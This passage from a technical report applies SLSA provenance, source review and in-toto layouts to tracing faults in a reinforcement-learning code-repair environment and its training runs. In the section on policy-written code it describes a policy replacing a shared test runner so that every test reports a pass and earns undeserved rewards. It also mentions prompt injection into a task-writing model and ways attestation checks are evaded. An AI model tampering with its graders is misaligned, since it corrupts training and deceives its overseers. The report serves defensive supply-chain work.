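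The rule also covers a project owner who logs into a running build to alter it, an example SLSA gives. A Level 3 platform would have to list that access among the external parameters, and the record would then fail the recipient's check. SLSA also recommends having few external parameters. If the maintainer moves PROJECT_COMMIT into a file in the repository, the recipient checks this setting too when checking the repository's commit.

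The rule for resolvedDependencies is much weaker, since completeness is only "best effort" even at Level 3. The control plane writes the record from outside the build, so it often can't observe in detail what the build's scripts do.

SLSA recommends listing files that a build script fetches, but a platform can omit them and still reach Level 3, so a test file can get into the image unrecorded. Docker's description of resolvedDependencies mentions Git repositories, archives that the Dockerfile adds by URL, and other images, but not files that a script downloads. Suppose the Dockerfile runs a script, setup.sh, which downloads an archive of shared test helpers, including a conftest.py. An attacker later replaces the archive on the server with one whose conftest.py reports every failed test as a pass. The next build uses the same commit, parameters and Level 3 platform, so the new image passes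 every required check.

An investigator who searches the provenance for the malicious archive's digest would then find nothing and might wrongly clear the affected training runs. The new image has a different digest, so comparing manifests would reveal the change but not its cause. BuildKit's completeness flag for dependencies may not help either. According to Docker, it is true when the build starts from a remote Git repository. In the example record it is true even though buildkit_hermetic is false, which means the build could have used the network, so it would be unwise to read the completeness flag without also checking buildkit_hermetic.

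A base image can cause a similar problem. The tag `python:3.12` may point to one image in March and another in April, while the Dockerfile and external parameters stay the same. BuildKit records the base image's digest, so an investigator could spot the change, but another Level 3 platform might not record it. The digest also doesn't describe the image's contents. If the April image includes a faulty test runner, the investigator has to learn that from the base image's own records, if it has any.

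The maintainer can close most of these gaps by pinning the base image's digest in the Dockerfile and keeping the test helpers in the repository. Turning off the network during the build's commands would then expose any missed download, because the build would probably fail.

Even a complete record of the package's build would omit the task data, the 40 images and the hosted judge, which repair-env uses only when it runs. SLSA treats each runtime dependency as a separate artifact with its own risks. A full release of repair-env therefore needs provenance from at least 42 builds (one for the package, 40 for the images and one for the task data), and the hosted judge would still have no provenance.

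### Tasks written by a model

Suppose that a language model wrote repair-env's 2,000 tasks. A script gives the model a working project and asks it to introduce a bug, describe the bug in a prompt, and write a reference fix and a hidden test. The script keeps the task only if the test fails on the broken code and passes on the fixed code. SLSA defines a build as a process that transforms input artifacts into output artifacts, and this script fits the definition (whether a training run also fits is a harder question). The provenance could look like this:

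| Field | Contents for a task-writing build |
|---|---|
| subject | Digests of the dataset file and the hidden tests |
| buildType | A document that explains the task-writing process |
| externalParameters | The script's repository and tag, the chosen model and the number of tasks |
| internalParameters | The type of GPU and the version of the software that runs the model |
| resolvedDependencies | Digests of the model's weights, the script's commit and the 40 images |
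| byproducts | The model's raw output, including the tasks that the script rejected |

The maintainer can keep the model's instructions, the random seed and the sampling settings in the script's repository, where the commit covers them. If investigators later find that the model put the same vulnerability in many of its reference fixes, they can search for the digest of its weights to find every dataset it helped generate.

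Running this build twice would probably produce different tasks, because language models usually choose words partly at random, and small numerical differences between machines can change the output even with a fixed seed. The build can still have provenance, because the record describes one execution, and its credibility comes from the platform that observed the execution and signed the record. SLSA also recognises repetition as a source of credibility, since nobody has to trust any single platform completely if several independent ones produce identical output. It doesn't require this, partly because some builds are hard to make reproducible. Identical output also wouldn't protect against a malicious source file or dependency, since every platform would include it.

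If the task-writing build isn't reproducible, an investigator can't test a suspicious record by running the build again, so the maintainer needs to save the tasks themselves. The raw output, which fits SLSA's description of a byproduct well, is also worth saving because it includes the rejected tasks. If the script's filter has a bug, those tasks may help show what it got wrong.

If a hosted model writes the tasks, the maintainer has no weights to hash. The build can still meet Level 3, because the level's isolation rule permits outside influence that the build itself requests. SLSA treats artifacts fetched during a build as dependencies, so the script can save the model's replies to a file and list the file's digest in resolvedDependencies to identify exactly what the model wrote.

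### The Source levels and the grader

Build provenance can show that grade.py came from a particular commit, but not who wrote the commit or whether anyone reviewed it. SLSA's Source track, which has four levels in version 1.2, covers authorship and review.

| Level | Name | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Source Level 1 | Version controlled | A modern version control system stores and manages the source |
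| Source Level 2 | History & Provenance | The system preserves the history of each branch and issues evidence of who changed what and when |
| Source Level 3 | Continuous technical controls | The system enforces the organisation's own rules on chosen branches |
| Source Level 4 | Two-party review | Two trusted people agree to every change on protected branches |

SLSA rearranged these levels after the first release candidate of version 1.2, so descriptions of earlier drafts may not match.

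Keeping grade.py in Git is enough for Level 1 if the hosting service also issues a summary stating the level. At Level 2, nobody can rewrite the branch's history, so an investigator can find the commit that introduced the bug that counts a crashed test run as a pass, and work out which releases contain it. Level 2 also provides better evidence of authorship than plain Git, where a commit can carry someone else's name, because the hosting service records which authenticated account submitted the change.

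At Level 3, the maintainer could require every new version of grade.py to score a set of good and bad patches correctly before it reaches the main branch. A crashed test run would be a sensible case to include. The organisation must show that it enforced the rule continuously from a given revision. If someone turns the rule off to push an urgent fix, continuous enforcement restarts from a later revision.

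Level 4 requires two trusted people, one of whom may be the author, to agree to a change. Their approval has to cover the final version, so an author can't get a harmless change approved and then add a line to it. The requirement doesn't guarantee a good review. SLSA's list of threats it doesn't address includes reviewers who approve changes without reading them and changes that only look harmless.

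Exceptions to the review rule are also risky. SLSA describes a team that exempts documentation files, which lets an attacker submit a malicious program named help.md. A team might similarly exempt data files to save time. In repair-env, that exemption could cover the prompts, reference fixes and hidden tests, and editing a hidden test can change the reward as much as editing grade.py.

### Reviewing 2,000 tasks in object storage

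Large datasets are often kept in object storage, a service that stores files in "buckets" and serves them by name. If repair-env's task data is in Google Cloud Storage, SLSA classes each object there as a package artifact, meaning a file for distribution. SLSA defines source as something that people wrote or reviewed directly, and its Source levels apply to revisions in a source control system. A bucket can keep old versions of a file, but it doesn't normally manage reviews or issue source attestations. The tasks in the bucket therefore have no Source level of their own, even if somebody checked them carefully before the upload.

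The maintainer could keep the tasks in a Git repository and have a build platform copy them to the bucket. SLSA allows a build that only copies its input. The copy then has provenance that names the reviewed commit, and the training system can refuse any object without that provenance. SLSA recommends the same kind of check for the Codecov attack, in which the attacker uploaded a malicious file directly to a bucket.

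If the tasks are too large for Git, the repository could hold only a manifest of their digests. But a person reviewing a change would then see one 64-character string replacing another. Two people could approve the change and satisfy the formal rule without seeing the task. SLSA discusses a similar case, in which a reviewer sees only the raw bytes of a changed image file, and recommends that the review system display the image. A review system for task data would need to fetch the old and new versions of each task and show their prompts, starting files, reference fixes and hidden tests side by side.

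Even with good tools, reviewing 2,000 tasks at ten minutes each takes one person about 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks. If a trusted person wrote the tasks, one other reviewer is enough for Level 4. If a model wrote them, two people have to review each task, which doubles the total to about 667 hours.

SLSA allows an organisation to exempt a "trusted robot" from review, such as a program that updates dependencies or moves code between repositories. The robot's identity and code must be beyond any one person's control. A language model that writes tasks is a doubtful candidate, because its output depends on what it reads. If it bases its tasks on public bug reports, a stranger could plant instructions in one of them. Elsewhere, SLSA advises requiring two human reviews, not counting the robot, to guard against attacks through robot accounts.

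Unreviewed tasks can also get in through the first import. An organisation's claim to a Source level for a branch applies only from the revision where the claim starts. A maintainer could add all 2,000 tasks in one commit, turn on two-party review the next day and claim Level 4 for every later revision, even though nobody had reviewed most of the tasks in them.

Reviewing a random sample is more realistic but much weaker. A sample of 300 tasks has about a 96% chance of including at least one of 20 bad tasks, but only a 15% chance of including any particular one. Sampling wouldn't satisfy Level 4, which requires review of every change. SLSA lets organisations define their own properties, with names beginning "ORG_SOURCE_", so the maintainer could honestly report a sample review under a name such as ORG_SOURCE_TASKS_SAMPLED. The maintainer would also have to document what the name means and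 enforce the check.

Source records can also disappear. An organisation may remove content from a repository's history for legal or privacy reasons, for example if a task's starting files contain personal data. In Git, this changes the identifier of every later commit. A training run's log might then contain a commit identifier that no longer exists in the repository. It is therefore worth also logging the digests of the task files, which would still match any copies the laboratory had kept.

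### Verification summaries

A laboratory that buys environments from several suppliers may not want to check every attestation itself, and the suppliers may not want to reveal how they build them. SLSA's verification summary attestation (VSA) is useful to both. Someone the laboratory trusts examines the provenance, compares it with a policy and signs a short result. For the repair-env package, the result might contain these fields:

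| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| verifier | The identity of the service that did the checking |
| resourceUri | The package's address in the registry |
| policy | The address and digest of the rules |
| verificationResult | PASSED |
| verifiedLevels | Build Level 3 |
| dependencyLevels | Two dependencies at Build Level 3, five at Level 1 and four at Level 0 |

The laboratory should compare resourceUri with the address of the package it asked for. Otherwise an attacker could substitute a different package along with that package's genuine summary.

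Source control systems also issue a summary for each revision that records its Source level. SLSA version 1.2 is inconsistent about which levels these summaries can contain. Its instructions for source summaries allow only Levels 0 to 3, but the Source track has a Level 4, and another passage uses Level 4 as an example value.

The Level 3 result in the table applies only to the package. Four of its eleven dependencies have no Build level, and one of them could be the library that grade.py uses to read test results. SLSA levels are independent so that producers can make progress without waiting for all their suppliers. If a level covered dependencies, a producer would have to start with the compiler, then the compiler's own compiler, and so on. The levels also don't cover code quality or the producer's honesty, so a pass doesn't mean that the grader works.

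The optional dependencyLevels field gives only the number of dependencies at each level, so an investigator can't tell from these counts whether the package includes a particular faulty library. An empty list means that there are no dependencies, but if the field is missing, the checker makes no claim about them. Another optional field, inputAttestations, lists the digests of all the attestations that the checker examined. A laboratory that expects to trace faults later should ask for this field and make sure that someone keeps the attestations.

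### The draft Build Environment and Dependency tracks

SLSA's maintainers are working on two further tracks, which in early October 2026 were still in the working draft and not in the current version. The requirements of one of them, the Build Environment track, may change significantly, according to the project's *Current activities* page.

The Build Environment track covers the virtual machine or container in which a build runs, not training environments. Level 1 requires signed provenance for the machine's image, which the platform checks before using the image. Level 2 adds measurements, which are digests of the software that loads as the machine starts. The platform compares them with known good values before it assigns a build to the machine. At Level 3, trusted hardware also measures the system underneath, such as the software that runs the virtual machines. One passage of the draft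 describes Level 3 as protecting the machine for its whole lifetime, but the requirements cover only its state before the build begins.

These levels would give an investigator better evidence about the machines that built repair-env's images. They don't cover the containers the policy works in, although a training system could apply the same idea by checking each container before a rollout starts.

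The Dependency track is closer to the problem of the unlisted test file. It defines a new attestation, Dependency Ingestion Provenance, which records how a third-party file entered an organisation. The system that admits the file would issue one attestation per file, with the file's digest as the subject, and build provenance could refer to it by that digest. The draft has three levels:

- Level 1, "Inventoried", requires an attestation for each dependency, but the attestation need not have a signature.
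- Level 2, "Controlled", requires the organisation to route all its dependencies through the system, which checks that each file is intact and signs the attestation.
- Level 3, "Screened", blocks every other route and prevents a malicious dependency from reaching the signing key.

At Level 3, setup.sh would have had to download the archive of test helpers through the organisation's system, which would have recorded its digest, instead of straight from a stranger's server. The track's current draft excludes base images and runtime dependencies, so it doesn't cover repair-env's Python image or task data. It also doesn't cover the hosted judge, because SLSA counts something as a dependency only if it can have a digest.

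## Whether a reinforcement learning run counts as a build

To find which checkpoints repair-env affected, an investigator needs a record of each training run as well as records of how the environment was made. That record could also use SLSA provenance, with the checkpoint as the output and the environments among the inputs. Google argued in its October 2023 post *Increasing transparency in AI security* that SLSA already suits machine learning in general, but reinforcement learning is a harder case than the ones the post discusses.

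### Google's argument

A training process, like a build, turns input data into output data. This makes the training data a dependency, since the process uses it. Attackers can target the same points in both, including the source code, the process, the dependencies and the published file. Google concluded that the existing SLSA guidelines apply to training and that SLSA needs no extensions for machine learning.

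According to the post, such records are useful because inspecting a finished model can't establish whether someone has injected bad behaviour into it, much as it is hard to find malware by reverse engineering a program. They would also let a developer who learns of a vulnerability in a machine learning framework quickly look up which models need retraining.

Google added that SLSA needed more work to be fully useful here, particularly on how to describe datasets and pretrained models. This is a large gap for reinforcement learning because every run starts from a pretrained model and most environments contain a dataset. Google also recommended existing build platforms, such as GitHub Actions, only for training that needs no specialised chips, which excludes nearly all reinforcement learning on language models.

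In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) argue that SLSA and the signing service Sigstore largely overlook the history of the data, how models change over time and how they behave when they run. They propose separate in-toto predicates for claims about training, covering dataset digests, sampling policies, code, library versions, hyperparameters, random seeds and hardware. Most of these items would also fit into SLSA's fields with a suitable buildType, so the disagreement with Google may be smaller than it sounds. The paper is a position paper without measurements, and its list does not include graders or rollouts.

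### The checkpoint as an output

SLSA provenance needs a subject with a digest. A checkpoint is a good subject because it is a fixed set of files, so a developer can sign a manifest of it as for any other model. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that a processor took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, depending on the hash algorithm.

The developer has to decide which files to include. The weights are enough to identify a deployed model, but resuming training from a checkpoint also requires the state of the optimizer, which calculates each weight change. AdamW, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight. If someone altered those averages between training sessions, the next update would be different even though the weights had the same digest. It is best to record separate digests for the weights and the optimizer state, so that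 anyone can match a released model to the record without the optimizer files.

### Data that the run generates

When a model learns by imitation, its training examples exist before training starts, and they fit Google's description of a dependency well. In reinforcement learning, only the tasks exist at the start, and sometimes not even those. The policy generates the rollouts during training, and each update changes the policy that generates the next ones. With batches of 4,096, as in INTELLECT-3, a run of 1,000 updates produces about 4.1 million rollouts.

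A reinforcement learning run can still be a build even though it generates rollouts and then trains on them, because compilers also write intermediate files and read them back. The training system doesn't fetch the rollouts, so they belong with the byproducts rather than the dependencies, and the record needs only one digest for the whole rollout log.

The difference does affect how an investigator searches. If a published dataset contains a poisoned example, the dataset's digest leads to every run that used it. In reinforcement learning, the harmful example may be a rollout with a reward it didn't deserve. That rollout exists in only one run, so nobody outside the run has a digest to search for. The investigator has to search for the cause, such as the faulty grade.py, and then read the rollout log to see its effect.

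### Live services and changes by hand

A reinforcement learning run has difficulty meeting Level 3's rule that the record must list every external parameter, because people can influence the run from outside. The company that hosts repair-env's judge can replace the model behind it, which changes the rewards and then the weights. An engineer watching the rewards can lower the learning rate (the size of each weight change), drop an environment, or patch grade.py during the run.

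Read literally, the rule forbids all of this. However, the training system can list the judge's replies as a dependency, just as a task-writing build can list a hosted model's replies. The company still influences the run, but the record then identifies the replies through which it did so.

The engineer's change is harder to accommodate. The record holds only one set of external parameters, but the run used one learning rate for 400 updates and half that rate afterwards, so no single value is correct. A Level 3 platform would have to either block the change or end the build at that point.

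Changes that the training code makes automatically are less of a problem. RLVE raises the difficulty of its tasks as the policy improves, and INTELLECT-3's software stops sampling problems that the policy always solves. Both changes follow from the recorded code and the rollouts, so no one outside the run makes them.

### Code that the policy writes

In a code-repair environment, the policy chooses commands and the training system executes them. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a training platform that forbids users from running arbitrary code. It argues that anyone who could run such code on the platform's machines could bypass the attestation, falsify the record or tamper with the files. A platform for repair-env can't adopt that rule, because the environment exists to run the policy's code.

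Ordinary build platforms face a milder version of the problem because they run scripts from customers they don't trust. Level 3 requires platforms to protect the signing key and isolate builds from each other. Both measures would also help against the policy's code, but neither protects one part of a build from another part.

Suppose a whole training run is one build and its containers share a folder of downloaded packages. In one attempt, the policy replaces the test runner in that folder with a version that reports every test as a pass. Later attempts load the altered test runner and earn undeserved rewards. If the tampering also raised the first attempt's reward, the next update makes this kind of tampering more likely. The tampering doesn't expose the signing key or affect any other build, so the run could still satisfy Level 3, and its record could still list the correct version of repair-env.

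The developer needs stricter isolation than SLSA requires. Each attempt should start in a new container from a listed image, with no storage that other attempts can read. The trainer and the service that signs the record should run on separate machines. It also helps to copy the policy's changes into a second, clean container before running the hidden tests, because the policy may have altered the tools in the first one.

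### What to compare the record with

Someone who checks provenance needs an idea of what a good record looks like, and according to SLSA, this gets harder as the amount of information grows. For an ordinary package, the checker may only need to know the right repository and build process. A training run can have hundreds of settings, and few people know the correct value of each.

A laboratory can make the check manageable by reviewing the whole configuration before the run and storing it in a repository that the platform reads from. The checker then compares one commit and a list of approved environment digests. SLSA warns about configurations that are assembled on a user's computer and then sent to the platform, because a recipient may be unable to trace the result back to the repository. A launch script that merges several settings files on a researcher's laptop would have this problem.

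Someone checking a reinforcement learning run has no expected digest for the checkpoint, because repeating the run normally gives different rollouts and so different weights. Rebuilding a Debian package, by contrast, usually gives an identical file. A customer outside the laboratory may not even know which environments the run was supposed to use, so they can check little beyond who signed the record.

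Tracing requires less than this kind of approval. To find out whether a run loaded the faulty grade.py, an investigator needs an accurate list of digests from the run, but nobody has to have decided beforehand what the list should contain.

### Splitting a run into segments

A developer can deal with changes during a run by recording it as several builds. A run segment is a stretch of a training run during which every recorded input stays fixed. When someone changes an input, the training system saves a checkpoint, closes the segment and starts another from that checkpoint. For segment k,

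Cₖ = Train(Cₖ₋₁, Tₖ, Eₖ, Xₖ).

Here Cₖ is the checkpoint at the end of the segment, including the optimizer state, Tₖ is the training code and its settings, and Eₖ is the list of environment digests. Xₖ is everything nobody can fix in advance, such as random choices and the judge's replies. The platform can identify Cₖ₋₁, Tₖ and Eₖ by digest when the segment starts, but it can only log Xₖ as the segment runs.

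A hypothetical run of 1,000 updates uses repair-env and one mathematics environment. An engineer lowers the learning rate after update 400 and installs the corrected version of repair-env after update 650.

| Segment | Updates | Starts from | repair-env version | Why it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–400 | C₀, the pretrained model | 1.4.0 | Lower learning rate |
| 2 | 401–650 | C₁ | 1.4.0 | New version of repair-env |
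| 3 | 651–1,000 | C₂ | 1.4.1 | End of the run |

The provenance for segment 2 could look like this:

| Field | Contents for segment 2 |
|---|---|
| subject | Digests of C₂'s weights and optimizer state |
| buildType | A document that explains how the trainer runs a segment |
| externalParameters | The configuration repository and tag, and the range of updates |
| internalParameters | The number and type of GPUs, and the driver version |
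| resolvedDependencies | Digests of C₁, the configuration and training code commits, both environments, and the file of judge replies |
| builder.id | The laboratory's training cluster |
| byproducts | Digest of the rollout log |

The builder.id has to identify a specific instance of the training software, not just the software. In SLSA's example, a specific instance of Tekton, a tool for running builds, can be a build platform, but the Tekton software itself can't.

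Segment 3 used only the corrected repair-env, but its final checkpoint still derives from weights trained partly in the faulty version. An investigator therefore has to trace the starting checkpoints back to C₀. The pretrained model also needs its own record, since its earlier training may have used a faulty environment.

#### What segments cost

Most training systems save checkpoints anyway, so the extra storage comes from the ones at segment boundaries. For a model with 106 billion parameters, like INTELLECT-3, storing each weight and its two running averages at four bytes apiece takes about 1.3 terabytes. At the slowest speed that Gan and Ghodsi's GPT2-XL figures imply, one processor would take a little over an hour to hash it. Splitting the work evenly among 64 processors would reduce this to about a minute, and training can continue during the hashing.

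The boundary between segments may be a bigger burden. Many training systems keep generating rollouts while the weights change, so some rollouts will be unfinished when a segment ends. Waiting for them to finish leaves expensive hardware idle. Discarding them mostly removes long rollouts, which could push the policy towards tasks it can finish quickly. If the system labels them and carries them into the next segment, that segment's record has to list both the unfinished rollouts and the old environment they came from as inputs.

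If each boundary adds a ten-minute wait, the invented run loses 20 minutes. A 30-day run with a change every day has 29 boundaries and loses just under five hours, or about 0.7% of its time. Engineers may mind the loss of flexibility more, because they can no longer adjust a running job without closing a segment. In return, the laboratory gets a checkpoint from just before each change. If a newly added environment is faulty, the laboratory can restart from that checkpoint instead of from the beginning.

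#### What segments miss

If the company that runs the hosted judge changes its model, the segment's list of inputs stays the same. The log contains the judge's replies, but no segment boundary marks the change.

The list can also be wrong about files the laboratory does control. A large run may load repair-env on hundreds of machines, and one of them might use a cached copy of version 1.3.0. If the platform copies the version number from the configuration, the record will show 1.4.0 for every machine. Each machine should hash the files it has loaded and report the digest, and the platform should list every digest it receives, including unexpected ones.

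Segments are also coarse. Segment 1 covers 400 updates, or about 1.6 million rollouts if the batches are the size of INTELLECT-3's. Its record would list repair-env even if only 16 of those rollouts came from a faulty task and the trainer discarded all 16.

Finally, an administrator of the cluster could edit the weights or settings without closing the segment, which Level 3 doesn't prevent.

### Atlas, Sentry and AIBoMGen

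Three research systems implement parts of such a record. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) signs a record of each step in a model's development. Gan and Ghodsi's Sentry checks models and datasets as they load, and AIBoMGen signs a bill of materials for each training job. None was tested on reinforcement learning.

| | Atlas | Sentry | AIBoMGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Inputs, outputs and the machine that ran the step | Models and datasets on loading | Inputs, settings, container and outputs of a job |
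| What users must trust | The processor's security hardware, the log and the checking service | The machines that sign and check, and the key system | The platform and its operator |
| Measured cost | Under 8% extra training time, in preliminary tests | 5% of data-loading time for text and 13% for images, in batches of 32 | 0.35 to 0.39 seconds per job |
| Tested on | Fine-tuning BERT and a search-result ranking model | Hashing five models and two datasets | Small classification and regression jobs |

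Atlas is designed for developers who rent computers from a company they don't fully trust. Training runs inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. The processor can sign measurements of the software that started there. An attestation client hashes the files that enter and leave each step, then signs a record of the hashes with a key generated inside the protected area. Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a reader can trace a model back through earlier steps. The records are kept in an append-only log, so old ones are hard to replace. Run segments need records linked in the same way.

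Atlas doesn't try to defend against physical attacks on the hardware, or against side channels, in which an attacker learns secrets from things like timing. Spoczynski and colleagues also describe limited support for attesting GPUs, and they leave training across several protected machines to future work. A large reinforcement learning run would need both GPU attestation and training across several protected machines, and attestation would also have to cover the machines that run the containers and graders. Their figure of 8% is therefore a poor guide to the overhead of attesting such a run.

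Sentry would help with the stale-copy problem, because it checks the data that reaches the GPU. It can do this quickly by computing digests on the GPU itself, up to 269 times faster than on an ordinary processor for models and 180 times faster for datasets. Training systems usually shuffle their data, so Sentry uses a digest that doesn't depend on the order. If M₁ to Mₙ are the items in a dataset, h is a hash function and q is a fixed number, the digest is

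D = h(M₁) + h(M₂) + … + h(Mₙ) mod q.

Sentry adds up the hashes as items arrive and compares the total with the signed digest after the last one. This works when each item arrives exactly once. A reinforcement learning trainer may draw one task 50 times and another never, and then the totals won't match. The comparison also happens at the end of the pass, after the model has already learned from the data. A digest for each task would avoid both problems but make the signed file larger.

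Most of repair-env never reaches a GPU, because the containers and grade.py run on CPUs and the hosted judge runs elsewhere. Sentry could check the starting checkpoint and the weights of a judge that the laboratory runs itself. It doesn't attest the training computation, so a run with authentic inputs and altered training code would still pass its checks.

AIBoMGen takes the simplest approach to trust by having an independent operator run the training. Users upload a dataset, a model and settings, and the platform runs one of a few approved workflows. It then hashes the files and signs an in-toto record and a bill of materials in the CycloneDX format. In Vandendriessche and colleagues' timing tests, jobs trained for 13 to 231 seconds on one machine with a consumer graphics card. Producing the record added about 3% to the time of the shortest jobs and 0.2% to that of the longest. A job with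 terabytes of checkpoints would spend much longer on hashing.

To support repair-env, the operator would have to vet and integrate it, and do so again for version 1.4.1. The platform would also have to let the policy run code, which its security argument rules out. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that trusted execution environments could eventually allow more user code. Their future work also includes automatic links between the records of different jobs, which a run with several segments would need. A poisoned dataset in the correct format passes the platform's checks, although the signed record would help find the affected models later.

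### Checking updates without trusting the trainer

All three systems require trust in somebody's machines. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system intended to remove the need to trust the trainer. It treats each update almost as a separate segment, recording a fingerprint of the weights and optimizer state before the update, a digest of the data, and another fingerprint afterwards. It then repeats a random sample of the updates to check that the recorded data produces the recorded result.

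Hashing every weight after every update would be slow, so the fingerprint uses a smaller summary. For each weight matrix θ, the system hashes θQ, where Q is a fixed matrix with fewer columns. A cheat that leaves θQ unchanged has to alter many weights at once, which makes it easier to catch when the system repeats the update. In tests on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11% for the largest model. The fast version still assumes that the trainer can't forge or modify a disguised program that signs the records.

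A checker with access to the model and the training data can also use the records to determine whether a given piece of data was absent from training, which could help a laboratory clear its past runs. In reinforcement learning, though, the checker repeats an update from an existing batch of rollouts and rewards. This can confirm that the rollouts led to the new weights, but not that the policy produced the rollouts in repair-env or that grade.py assigned the rewards.

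Zero-knowledge proofs don't need even the disguised program. They let a trainer prove that a computation followed stated rules without revealing the data, and the verifier relies on the mathematics of the proof instead of a trusted machine. But the proofs require a lot of computation. Liu and Sharma cite an earlier system that takes just under a second per update for a network of 10 million parameters, and INTELLECT-3 has more than 10,000 times as many.

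Researchers have made the problem smaller by proving only part of the training. In LoRA, the original weights W stay fixed and the trainer adjusts two much thinner matrices, B and A, so that a layer uses W + BA. *VeriLoRA* (2025) claims the first zero-knowledge proof system for this method. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports that each update takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove, and that anyone can check the final proof in under 200 milliseconds. At that rate, 1,000 updates would need between 4.7 and 8.7 hours of proving. These numbers deserve some caution because they come from a preprint with a good deal of material on unrelated subjects such as Wi-Fi sensing.

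Akgül and colleagues' method also requires the trainer to commit to the dataset before training and to prove that every batch came from it, but rollouts don't exist before training. The trainer could commit to each batch as the policy produces it, but the proof would then take the rollouts and rewards as given, as a repeated update does in Liu and Sharma's system. To show where they came from, the proof would have to cover every word the policy generated and every program that ran in its container, from the shell to the hidden tests. The hosted judge would need a separate proof from the company that runs it. For the foreseeable future, a laboratory could at best use a proof for the weight updates and would still have to trust the machines that run repair-env.

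## in-toto attestations for the steps of making and checking an environment

SLSA provenance covers one build at a time. Before repair-env reaches a training run, people also write its tasks, test the reference fixes and review the grader. Even if each step has its own signed record, someone could change a file after the reviewers approve it and before the build platform uses it.

In-toto is meant to close this kind of gap between steps. In *in-toto*, Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues (2019) give the example of the Linux Mint operating system. Attackers broke into the project's web server and redirected users to a modified disk image, even though every package in the image had a signature.

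### Layouts and links

The original design has three roles. The project owner writes and signs a layout, which lists the steps for making the software and who may do each one. The "functionaries" are the people and machines that do the work, and each signs a record of its step, called a link. The client, who receives the finished software, checks the links against the layout. For repair-env, the client is the training system.

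A layout has an expiry date, the functionaries' public keys, a list of steps and a list of inspections, which are commands for the client to run on the finished software. Each step has a name and these fields:

- `expected_materials` and `expected_products` hold rules about the files that go into the step and come out of it.
- `pubkeys` lists the keys that may sign the link.
- `threshold` is the minimum number of signed links. If it is 2, two functionaries must do the step separately and report the same results.
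- `expected_command` is the command that the functionary should run.

A link contains the command, the path and digest of every input and output file, and byproducts such as printed messages and the return value. It also has a field called `environment`, which describes the machine, not the training environment.

The file rules work like firewall rules. CREATE lets a step produce a new file, and ALLOW and DISALLOW accept or reject files whose paths fit a pattern. MATCH requires a file in one step to have the same digest as the corresponding file in another. Torres-Arias and colleagues recommend ending every rule list with a DISALLOW for all remaining files.

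The client then checks the release as follows:

1. It verifies the owner's signature on the layout and checks that the layout hasn't expired.
2. For each step, it discards links without a valid signature from an authorised key and checks that enough links remain.
3. It applies the file rules to all the links.
4. It runs the inspections and applies the rules again, because an inspection may produce new files.

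Torres-Arias and colleagues' algorithm doesn't compare the command in a link with the expected one. It checks return values only if the owner writes an inspection for them, so a link from a failed test run could pass. In their measurements with software from the monitoring company Datadog, the whole check added less than 0.6 seconds to an installation.

### A layout for repair-env

Suppose the maintainer of repair-env acts as project owner and divides the work into five steps.

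| Step | Who signs | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| write-tasks | The task team | Any | Dataset file, hidden tests, grade.py, test helpers, Dockerfiles |
| run-references | The test server | Dataset file, hidden tests, grade.py and helpers, all from write-tasks | results.json |
| review-grader | Two of three reviewers | Hidden tests, grade.py, helpers and Dockerfiles, all from write-tasks | None |
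| build-images | The build platform | Helpers and Dockerfiles, as reviewed | images.json |
| publish | The release manager | Dataset file, hidden tests and grade.py, as reviewed or written; results.json; images.json | The package and its manifest |

The third step in the layout has a threshold of 2, so a complete release has six links. Here is the entry for build-images, with a description in parentheses in place of the key:

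```
{
  "name": "build-images",
  "threshold": 1,
  "pubkeys": ["(the build platform's key)"],
  "expected_command": "images/build.sh",
  "expected_materials": [
    ["MATCH", "helpers/*", "WITH", "MATERIALS", "FROM", "review-grader"],
    ["MATCH", "images/*", "WITH", "MATERIALS", "FROM", "review-grader"],
    ["DISALLOW", "*"]
  ],
  "expected_products": [
    ["CREATE", "images.json"],
    ["DISALLOW", "*"]
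  ]
}
```

The two MATCH rules require the build platform to use exactly the files that the reviewers saw. One of these files is conftest.py, which pytest loads automatically. After the review, someone with access to the shared folder replaces it with a version that reports every failed test as a pass. The links then contain these digests:

| Link | Digest of helpers/conftest.py |
|---|---|
| write-tasks (output) | 4af2… |
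| review-grader (input, both reviewers) | 4af2… |
| build-images (input) | 91d7… |

The MATCH rule fails and the training system refuses the release. An investigator can also see that the change happened between the review and the build. The release manifest alone wouldn't have exposed the change, because the maintainer writes the manifest after the build and would have listed the faulty images' digests as correct. The rule also catches accidental errors, such as a build that uses last month's copy of the helpers.

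The links cover grade.py as a separate file, but the training system receives it inside an archive, so the package needs one more check. Torres-Arias and colleagues describe an inspection that opens a Python package and confirms it contains only the expected source files. The maintainer could add a similar inspection to repair-env's layout.

### Changes inside an authorised step

Now suppose a member of the task team puts the malicious conftest.py in place before write-tasks ends. All the links contain the digest 91d7…, and every rule passes. The client's check can't detect the problem, though the reviewers might notice it when they read the file. The bug in grade.py 1.4.0 that counts a crashed test run as a pass would also pass the check, because it was in the file from the start.

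The build step has a similar weakness. If images/build.sh downloads a different conftest.py and puts it into the images, the input digests are still correct. The only output is images.json, and the CREATE rule accepts any contents for a new file.

Torres-Arias and colleagues assume that no functionary is malicious, and they treat a malicious one as equivalent to a stolen key. The resulting attacks include what they call "product modification", in which the attacker supplies an altered output, and the "fake-check", in which the attacker supplies evidence of a check that didn't take place or didn't succeed. The review-grader step is especially exposed to fake checks because it has no output to examine, and a reviewer who signs without reading produces the same link as a careful one. The in-toto specification also assumes that no two developers collude and that the owner has chosen tests and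 reviews that give meaningful guarantees.

The rules still limit the damage if someone steals the build platform's key. The thief can falsify images.json but can't change the hidden tests. But someone with the owner's key can rewrite the whole layout, so the owner should keep that key offline.

A higher threshold also helps, but it is harder to use for some steps than for others. Two test servers can run the reference fixes, provided that results.json leaves out timings and the hosted judge returns the same verdicts to both. Two build platforms would need to produce identical images, and a single timestamp could make the images differ even if neither platform had been tampered with.

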